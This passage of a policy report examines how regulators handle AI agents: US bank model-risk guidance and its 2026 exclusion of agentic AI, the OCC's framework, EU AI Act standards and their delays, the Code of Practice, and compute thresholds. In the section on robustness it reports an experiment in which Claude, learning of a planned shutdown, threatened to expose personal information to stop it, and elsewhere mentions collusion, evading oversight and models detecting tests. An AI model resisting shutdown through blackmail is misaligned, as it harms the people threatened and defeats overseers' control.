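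AI agents could make such combinations more common. If thousands of investors used agents built on the same model, the agents might respond to bad news by selling the same shares at once, with every order inside its limits. An exchange sees all the orders in its own market and can pause trading, though the pauses in April 2020 did not keep the oil price above zero. When agents send e-mails or order goods, there is usually no comparable body that can see what all of them are doing and stop them.

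## Bank guidance on model risk, from 2011 to the exclusion of AI agents

The market access rule required brokers to review their own controls every year, but Knight never considered in its review what would happen if its order router malfunctioned. US bank supervisors have relied on the same kind of self-examination for most of the calculations behind a bank's decisions. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, they asked banks to test, document and question their own models. The guidance was almost entirely about process, with no limit on losses and no prescribed technique. It lasted fifteen years, well into the era of machine learning. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced it with a looser version that excludes AI agents.

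### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance together on 4 April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) used "model" in a much wider sense than the AI model inside an agent. It defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert opinions, as long as the output was a number. Bond-pricing formulas counted, as did the value-at-risk models that banks used to set their capital.

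The supervisors were concerned that a model could contain an error, or that a sound model could be used for the wrong purpose. For example, a model that accurately predicts mortgage defaults may give managers misleading predictions if they apply it to restaurant loans.

If a bank built a model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant would default, the developers had to document the model's purpose, theory and data in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. They also had to test it, including with extreme inputs, to find where it became unreliable. Staff who had not built the model and would not use it then had to validate it. The bank kept an inventory of its models, including those still in development and those recently retired.

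Validators first judged whether the model's design made sense, which the supervisors called "conceptual soundness". Once the model was in use, they checked whether changes in customers or markets had made it less reliable, and compared its predictions with what happened, as in the backtest for value at risk. The bank had to review each model at least once a year. Its internal auditors assessed the whole arrangement, and its board had to keep the overall risk from models within the bank's tolerance.

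The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the incentive if their bonus depends on a quick approval, or the influence if a trading desk can ignore their objections.

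The supervisors did not expect a model's users to provide this criticism, because people rarely question a result that benefits them. They also warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic when markets are calm, so validation matters then too. UBS's 2,100 trading days without an exception were one such calm period.

### From fixed weights to machine learning

A typical credit model in 2011 gave each fact about an applicant, such as income or missed payments, a fixed weight, and a validator could ask whether each weight was reasonable. Banks later adopted machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past loans and may combine hundreds of decision trees to produce one score. The score is still a quantitative estimate, so the definition still applied. Validators can compare predicted with actual defaults in the same way for either kind of model.

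Conceptual soundness was harder to judge for a program that had found its own patterns. The 2011 text called for developers to explain the theory behind a model and generally support it with published research, but such a program has no theory to explain. According to the 2026 version, other evidence may be more practical for some models, such as measures of interpretability (how far people can understand a model's results) or comparison with other models.

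The supervisors explained how to apply the 2011 text without changing it. In 2021 they issued a statement on systems that detect money laundering and asked how banks applied the model guidance to those systems. They did not intend the statement to change any rule, according to Banking Exchange's *Regulators reviewing money laundering artificial intelligence rules*. That year, several agencies also asked for comments on AI more generally. The CFPB's *Request for information and comment on financial institutions' use of artificial intelligence* asked what controls firms had over AI and whether they needed any rules clarified.

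In October 2025 a bankers' association, CBA (2025), asked the government to clarify how the guidance applied to AI. That year the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate every model annually. The 2011 letter had asked for a yearly *review*, which could be much lighter than a full validation, but the OCC evidently thought some banks needed the clarification.

Language models fit the definition less well. A program that drafts a reply to a complaint produces text, and an agent that refunds a disputed payment takes an action. Neither is a quantitative estimate, but the software calculates probabilities at every step, so a bank could argue for or against treating it as a model. If the bank treated an agent as a model, it had to validate a system that another company had built, might not fully explain and could retire after little more than a year. A footnote in the 2011 guidance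 still called for a "rigorous control process" for systems that a bank did not treat as models.

### What changed on 17 April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is the three agencies' replacement for the 2011 guidance. It keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring but relaxes most of the details.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
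| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only a "complex" method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such theory do not count |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
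| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
| Who validates | Generally staff who did not build the model and do not use it | People with enough independence to be objective, wherever they sit in the bank |
| Inventory of models | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Written before generative AI | Excluded |

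Smaller banks can still fall within the guidance if they rely heavily on complex models. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. Sullivan & Cromwell read the narrower definition as an attempt to reduce the number of systems covered and to help banks that had been unsure which tools counted.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner cannot criticise a bank merely for having no inventory of its models. The examiner would have to show that the bank was breaking a law or operating unsafely, which is much harder to do before anything has gone wrong.

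The old guidance was stronger in practice, and perhaps in law. In the 2011 letter, SR 11-7, regulators told all banks to bring their policies into line with "supervisory expectations". An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being called guidance.

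Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For anything the guidance does not cover, a bank's own risk management and governance "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". The principles still apply to other kinds of AI, so a machine-learning credit model remains covered.

The footnote does not define either kind of AI, and the boundary may be awkward to apply. Suppose a bank gives each card payment a fraud score. The guidance applies if a conventional machine-learning model produces the score but not if a generative model does, even though a wrong score would block the customer's card in either case. An exclusion based on technique has the same weakness as a design rule, because a change of software can move a system in or out of scope without changing what it does.

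### Prudence or retreat?

Supporters of the exclusion think a fixed framework could not keep up with the technology. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece from June 2026, argues that full validation before use is nearly impossible for systems that suppliers update continuously and users keep applying to new purposes. It also warns that caution can leave banks exposed, because criminals can attack with AI immediately, while a bank's defensive tools must first go through a validation process designed for forecasts of loan losses.

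The earlier opinion piece accepts that the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, a model had an owner and an independent validator. But when several agents work together, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and a mistake can pass through all of them with no one clearly responsible. The author expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests its agents, and thinks the bank should be able to name the person accountable for each one.

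Both authors believe that banks must still manage these risks, but they disagree about whether supervisors should say how. The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe a testing method, but SR 11-7 mostly left the method open. A bank can list its agents, make someone responsible for each, and have independent staff question how it uses them, whichever AI model the agents run on. Rapid change mainly undermines validation before use, so the agencies could have relaxed that part for agents and kept the rest.

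The exclusion may also matter less than it seems, because the agencies had already said they would not enforce the guidance itself. Even if the guidance had covered agents, an examiner could not have criticised a bank merely for ignoring it. But a validator could have cited it when arguing with an impatient business manager.

Some politicians want stricter rules. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general had asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. In October, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed as AI-related risks grow.

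### What examiners use in the meantime

The agencies did not present the exclusion as final. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced their plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative AI and agents. The request was still only planned in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, so its questions remain unknown.

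By June, examiners had already begun to ask about AI during routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the agency's new name for AI, adopted after an executive order that autumn. A change of name can make a rule harder to apply, so the OCC defined "super intelligence" by referring to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law, together with the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities.

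In a footnote, the OCC (2026) explains that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the other kinds. The OCC was one of the three agencies that excluded agents as too novel, and less than seven months later it had written sixteen sections on how to examine them. The sections cover human approval, vendors, testing and recovery from failures, among other subjects.

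The OCC suggests that banks classify a system by the consequences of failure, its freedom to act and the amount of human oversight. It points out that a simple program following fixed rules could be riskier than a sophisticated model if the simple program can start payments and the sophisticated one only drafts internal documents. The April definition would leave out both programs. Classifying by consequences avoids the problem with the fraud score, because the risk of blocking a customer's card is the same whichever software produced the score.

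The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. Most of its advice describes what a bank "may" do, such as record which data an agent can reach and which actions it can take, or adapt the frequency and independence of validation to a model that changes often. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly. Supporters of the April exclusion could say that optional, regularly updated guidance is right for a new technology, but the framework's existence also weakens their claim that April was too early to write anything.

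### How British and Canadian supervisors kept AI in scope

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models. The principles closely resemble SR 11-7, but their definition of a model also covers qualitative outputs. The definition can therefore cover an agent's written answer or recommendation, even though it doesn't mention language models.

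The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, including a duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers and a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers to serious harm.

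Canada's bank supervisor published a guideline on model risk in September 2025 that explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The guideline takes effect in May 2027.

All three countries leave most of the detail to banks, but they differ in what an examiner can cite. A British examiner can apply the general principles on models to an agent, while an American one has to rely on the bank's wider risk management or the law on unsafe practices. It is too early to tell whether British or Canadian banks have fewer accidents with AI as a result.

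### Whether planning changes results

Much AI regulation, including the risk-management duties in the EU's AI Act, assumes that firms behave more safely when they have to examine their own risks. The best evidence for this comes from factories. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied laws that fourteen US states adopted to reduce toxic pollution. The laws required plants to examine how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan to use less, but generally let them decide whether to carry it out.

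Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants through the 1990s and compared changes in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others. They were also more likely to change their production methods to create less waste. The extra reduction seems to have lasted about six years.

This is stronger evidence than anything available on the bank or trading rules, because it has a comparison group and measures pollution itself. But the plants reported their own releases, and could stop reporting a chemical once they used little enough of it. States that passed the laws may also have differed from the others in ways the study could not fully account for.

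The results may not carry over to AI agents. A factory that wastes less solvent also saves money, so managers who are made to write a plan can find savings they had missed. A shop that adds checks to its refund agent pays for them every day and may never know which fraud they prevented. The effect may have faded because plants ran out of easy improvements, in which case it might last longer with agents, since each new model brings new faults to find. Or managers may have got used to the exercise and stopped taking it seriously, in which case frequent changes of model would only make them tire of it sooner.

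Critics of process-based rules expect the second outcome. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that companies can use internal compliance programmes to impress courts and regulators without changing how they behave. Bennear's study partly answers this criticism, since plants that merely filed plans would not have released fewer chemicals.

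Research on Australian mines helps explain why the same kind of rule can work in one place and fail in another. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009) found that mining companies had introduced detailed safety systems at head office. At some mines, people followed these systems mainly as a ritual, and workers and middle managers did not trust the company's motives. An auditor who read only the head office documents would have missed the difference between mines.

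A failure at JPMorgan shows how the same thing can happen under SR 11-7. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, the bank approved a new value-at-risk model for a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default. The model roughly halved the reported risk. Its operators copied data by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year.

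JPMorgan's independent model review group had approved this model. The bank's task force (2013) found that the reviewers may have hurried because the business wanted the model quickly, and may have been too willing to overlook its operational flaws. The reviewers were separate from the traders, as the guidance required, but lacked the influence that effective challenge depends on. An inspector could have confirmed the separation from an organisation chart, but to discover the lack of influence, they would have needed to know how often the group had rejected a model or delayed one that the business wanted.

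One failure cannot show whether SR 11-7 did more good than harm, and a study like Bennear's would be difficult because the guidance reached all the large banks at about the same time. Researchers could now make a rough comparison by examining losses from faulty models at banks just above and just below the $30 billion threshold, before and after April 2026. But many banks will probably keep their existing validation teams, and those above the threshold face no criticism merely for ignoring the guidance. If researchers found no difference, they would therefore learn little about the effect of a process-based rule that supervisors enforce.

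## The EU AI Act and the standards that came late

US bank supervisors excluded AI agents from their guidance because the technology was changing too quickly. The European Union addressed the same problem by stating in general terms what AI systems must achieve in its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, and leaving the details to separate standards. Technical committees write these standards and can revise them without asking legislators to amend the law. By early December 2026, the committees had finished only one of the main standards, and legislators had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain.

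### General law, detailed standards

The EU has regulated products this way since the 1980s. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 70 EU laws of this kind, on products from toys to pressure vessels. The law on toys, for example, requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale. The matching standard describes a small cylinder, and any part that fits inside it is too small. A manufacturer can test a toy in seconds, and a committee can change the cylinder without changing the law.

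Lawyers call the general demands in such a law essential requirements. For high-risk AI systems, they are in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission asks two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that fill in the details. The Commission then checks whether each published standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If so, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

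A firm that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Firms may comply in some other way, but then they have to show themselves that their systems meet the requirements.

Legislators expected this division between law and standards to cope with technical change. The Act defines an AI system by what it does and never uses "agent" as a legal category, which Nannini and colleagues regard as a deliberate way to avoid constant updates. The law's wording should therefore keep applying to new systems, but outsiders will know what to check only if the standards exist.

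### More than three years for one standard

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). More than 1,000 experts have contributed to the committee, which missed the deadline by a wide margin.

The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI. Nannini and colleagues explain that this standard covers risks to the organisation using it, whereas the Act covers risks to people outside the organisation. The committee also had to turn fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, into something a company can test, which no one had attempted in an earlier EU product standard. By early 2026 it was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts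 of the risk management draft alone.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC introduced emergency measures. One allowed a draft to be published without the usual final vote if national members approved it in the public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment. CEN and CENELEC promised in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) to deal with the comments in the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee's work, described other measures in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Small groups of experts who were already active would finish the late drafts, and new projects unrelated to the Commission's request would have to wait. A proposal for a separate standard on agents would probably have had to wait too.

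Legislators then moved the deadline for everyone else. The Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) became law on 8 July 2026. According to its preamble, late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

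Legislators needed less than eight months to amend the law, while the standards bodies took more than three years to produce their first standard. The method depends on standards being easier to change than the law. Revising a standard may still prove easier, but none of the AI standards has been revised yet.

In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed the remaining drafts as still in development. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published any of them since. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

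| Subject | Standard | Article of the Act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | In development |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | In development |
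| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 in January 2026 | 15 | No separate entry in the July list |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development |

Even the drafts' numbers have changed. In January 2026, prEN 18229-2 was the draft on accuracy and robustness, but by July it was the draft on transparency. A company that had cited the January number in its compliance plan would have had to correct it by July.

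The one finished standard, EN 18286, is about process. It requires a company to identify which essential requirements apply to each of its AI systems and to choose a way of meeting each one. It entered the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. But there is no harmonised standard on human oversight, so a company that follows EN 18286 will have to devise its own method of meeting that requirement.

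### When an agent's purpose is open

The shop's refund agent would probably avoid most of these duties anyway. In their survey of common agents, Nannini and colleagues treat customer service agents that issue refunds as high-risk only if they also feed into decisions on credit or insurance. Otherwise, the main duty under the AI Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If the shop bought the same software to screen job applicants, the software would be high-risk, and its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) would have to meet all the essential requirements.

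Classification by intended purpose works well when an agent's architecture changes, because an agent that screens applicants does the same job with a new model or framework. It works less well when nobody has decided the purpose in advance. For example, a manager might tell a general-purpose office agent to "fill the warehouse vacancy". The agent may then find a folder of applications, open it with a tool it normally uses for invoices, and rank the applicants, even though neither the provider nor the manager intended to use a recruitment system.

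The Commission published draft guidelines on this problem in May 2026. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limited its purpose and excluded high-risk uses, and did so consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same documents showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable. On this reading, the office agent would be high-risk from the start unless its provider had clearly ruled out recruitment.

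If the provider had ruled out recruitment and the shop used the agent for it anyway, the shop would legally become the provider. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help in such cases by supplying documentation, describing known weaknesses and giving access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that customers should not turn its system into a high-risk one. The same statement can therefore keep the original provider out of the high-risk rules and leave a small customer to meet them without its help.

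Some uses are hard to classify even when everyone knows what the agent does. Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether an agent that trains a company's own staff falls under the high-risk category for vocational training, and whether an agent that reads leases falls under the category for courts once a lease becomes evidence in a lawsuit. They also cite a 2023 exercise in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The law was still a draft then, so the final text and guidelines may have settled some of those cases.

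### Accuracy, robustness and oversight of an agent

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. The provider must state in the instructions what the level is and how it was measured. This suits a credit model, because the provider can compare its predictions with actual defaults. Gardhouse and colleagues object that many agents do work with no single right answer, such as dividing scarce housing aid between families. They add that the consistency requirement doesn't help much, because testers usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy over time.

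Their objection is weaker for narrow agents such as the shop's, because a refund is either owed or not. But accuracy measures only the result, and this limitation matters more when an agent chooses its own tools. Two agents could pay the right amount and get the same score even if one checked the claim by looking up the order and the other by reading the customer's correspondence with a different department.

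A system's declared level of accuracy may also not hold in a new setting. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine business in its offices, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later version did much better there, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation 5. An accuracy figure measured in Anthropic's offices would have been little help in predicting how the system would perform at the newspaper.

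The Act's robustness requirement fits agents better. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from dealing with people or other systems. This wording could easily cover a customer who talks an agent into a refund, whatever software the agent runs on. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the Act concentrates on technical faults, because it suggests achieving robustness through backup systems and fail-safe plans.

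In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers placed Claude in a simulated company and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. Claude read e-mails showing that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A backup would not have helped, because no component had failed. The Act lists backups only as a way robustness "may" be achieved, so a standard could also require tests for this kind of behaviour. If the committee instead treats the Act's examples as the whole requirement, those examples could become a design rule in practice, as the mention of SSL did in the payment card standard.

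Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output and stop it with a button or something similar. It does not prescribe a message format, so the redesign of MCP's `elicitation/create` in July 2026 would not have affected it. The stop requirement is difficult to meet in practice because the system must halt "in a safe state". An agent stopped halfway through a batch of refunds may have paid some customers without recording the payments, and stopping it does not recall e-mails it has already sent.

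Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards will sometimes be too late. If the provider's risk assessment shows that the remaining risk would be unacceptable, the agent must wait for a person's approval. To limit the delay, they suggest that the agent hold back only the steps that depend on the pending action and continue with the others. They also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. An employee who approves hundreds of requests an hour would be in that position.

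The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties. It must assign oversight to competent people and follow the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these duties clearly require it to set up the oversight measures the provider designed. Yet the deployer often decides which tools and accounts an agent can reach, and so has more control than anyone else over the damage an agent could do.

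Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour gradually changes in ways the provider cannot trace, because nobody can show that it still behaves as it did when the provider assessed it. The Omnibus has since postponed the duties, so providers now have until December 2027 to find a way to trace such changes.

### The Code of Practice and developers' own frameworks

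Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind inside most agents, have separate duties. Legislators added these duties late in the negotiations, and the usual standards process would have been too slow to fill in the details, so the Act provided for a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it in nine months, with comments from more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

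The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Each developer must write a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will find, measure and reduce serious risks, and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
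- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The developer sends the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also submit a report on the tests and safeguards for each model it releases. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model or hold it back.

The Code leaves so much to developers because its drafters had no settled method to prescribe. Tests for loss of control were new and changing, and the developers inventing them also knew their own models best. A developer can revise its framework when a better test appears, without anyone amending the Code. Because the framework is written down, the AI Office can also hold the developer to what it promised.

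This approach copes well with changes in agent design. Developers must test a model with the tools and scaffolding that would turn it into an agent, but the Code does not specify which ones. It also lists collusion between AI systems and the ability to evade oversight among the things to look for. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this approach more suitable for agents than the rules on high-risk systems, but weaker on remedies, because it offers little concrete guidance on controlling agents and does not discuss emergency stops.

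Some of the Code's general duties have already needed explaining. For example, developers must divide responsibility for risk among four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and independent assurance. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal interpretation of this duty and a detailed checklist for meeting it.

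### From principles to rules

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had recommended roughly this approach, a general duty followed by a checklist, for regulating developers of the most advanced AI. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require tests for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. As in the CFTC's debate, rules give firms more certainty but are harder to adapt than principles.

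Schuett and colleagues would therefore begin with principles, have regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time, at different rates. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

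A regulator could start by requiring operators of refund agents to prevent wrongful payments. If inspectors then found that the operators with the smallest losses all had a daily limit at the payment service, the regulator could make that limit compulsory, basing the rule on observed practice instead of a committee's forecast.

The EU has adopted only part of this sequence. The AI Office could plausibly supervise 24 signatories closely, but in late 2025 its staff of about 125 handled everything from research funding to enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues put its pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

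High-risk systems get much less supervision. Most providers assess their own systems, and no regulator has to approve a system before it goes on sale. JTC 21 is due to write the detailed rules, and its members have not been able to watch thousands of firms apply the requirements.

Requirements also don't always become more specific with experience. US bank supervisors loosened their guidance on model risk after fifteen years, and the CFTC replaced its detailed proposal on automated trading with three short principles. Schuett and colleagues' sequence therefore needs a regulator willing to write rules later, when the firms it supervises may have grown used to their freedom.

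### Vague duties, industry influence and missing proof

A provider cannot tell from Article 15 what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for its agent. The standards may not settle this either, since Gardhouse and colleagues expect them to offer ways of measuring accuracy but no minimum score. Authorities in 27 countries could reach different answers, and a firm might learn only after an accident that its own answer was wrong. A precise threshold would be easier to follow, but the same number could hardly suit both an agent that ranks job applicants and one that helps run a power grid.

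Relying on standards also gives private experts great influence over what the law means in practice. Most members of JTC 21 come from industry, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and few civil society groups can afford to take part. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that seventeen outside organisations have a formal link to the committee, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies. But the emergency measures of 2025 favoured people already involved, because active experts finished the drafts and other people's comments could wait for the next version. Critics of the Code of Practice likewise complained that large American developers had privileged access near the end of the drafting.

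The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a civil society group complained about secrecy. The standards bodies do not have to publish the minutes of their meetings with the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency*. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for the process or its outcomes. The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

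Firms have a different complaint, which is that the law may bind them before they have a recognised way to show that they comply. A large provider can pay lawyers and engineers to build its own case, but a small one depends on the standards. The Omnibus postponed the duties, which relieves firms for now but delays protection for the people the duties were meant to protect. A job applicant ranked by an agent, for example, will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's safeguards, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

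The standards may not be ready by the new date, 2 December 2027, either. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its public enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, any standard that has not entered public enquiry by the middle of December 2026 will miss that date. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards process fails, but it would have to start soon, and it would face the same unsettled questions about how to test an agent.

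## Compute thresholds and benchmarks as legal measures

EU legislators left most of the AI Act's technical detail to standards, but they wrote an exact compute threshold into the law. Under *Article 51*, published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of such models have extra duties, which the Code of Practice explains, including the duty in Article 55 to test the model.

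Training compute and benchmark scores are both proxies for danger. Compute is easy to check, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of it. Benchmarks come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but the best-known ones stop being useful within two years, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

### How to estimate training compute

A model contains billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train it on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

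training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the 10^26 operations in SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers.

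SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a revenue test. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a report on each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a shorter report.

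Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. DeepSeek reported that V3 still beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests the company ran.

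### More ability from the same training

DeepSeek then improved V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025 the company reported that this raised the model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%. By DeepSeek's later figures, the extra training took about 4% as many chip-hours as the original. Both laws include this computation in the total, but an extra 4% rarely moves a model across a threshold.

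Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after release. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74% of that year's AIME problems with one attempt at each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. The higher score required no further training, so anyone willing to pay for 64 attempts could have obtained it.

Developers can also pass ability from a large model to a small one by distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's answers. DeepSeek did this with 800,000 examples. One resulting model, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on the AIME mathematics test, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This score does not measure danger, but distillation is not limited to mathematics.

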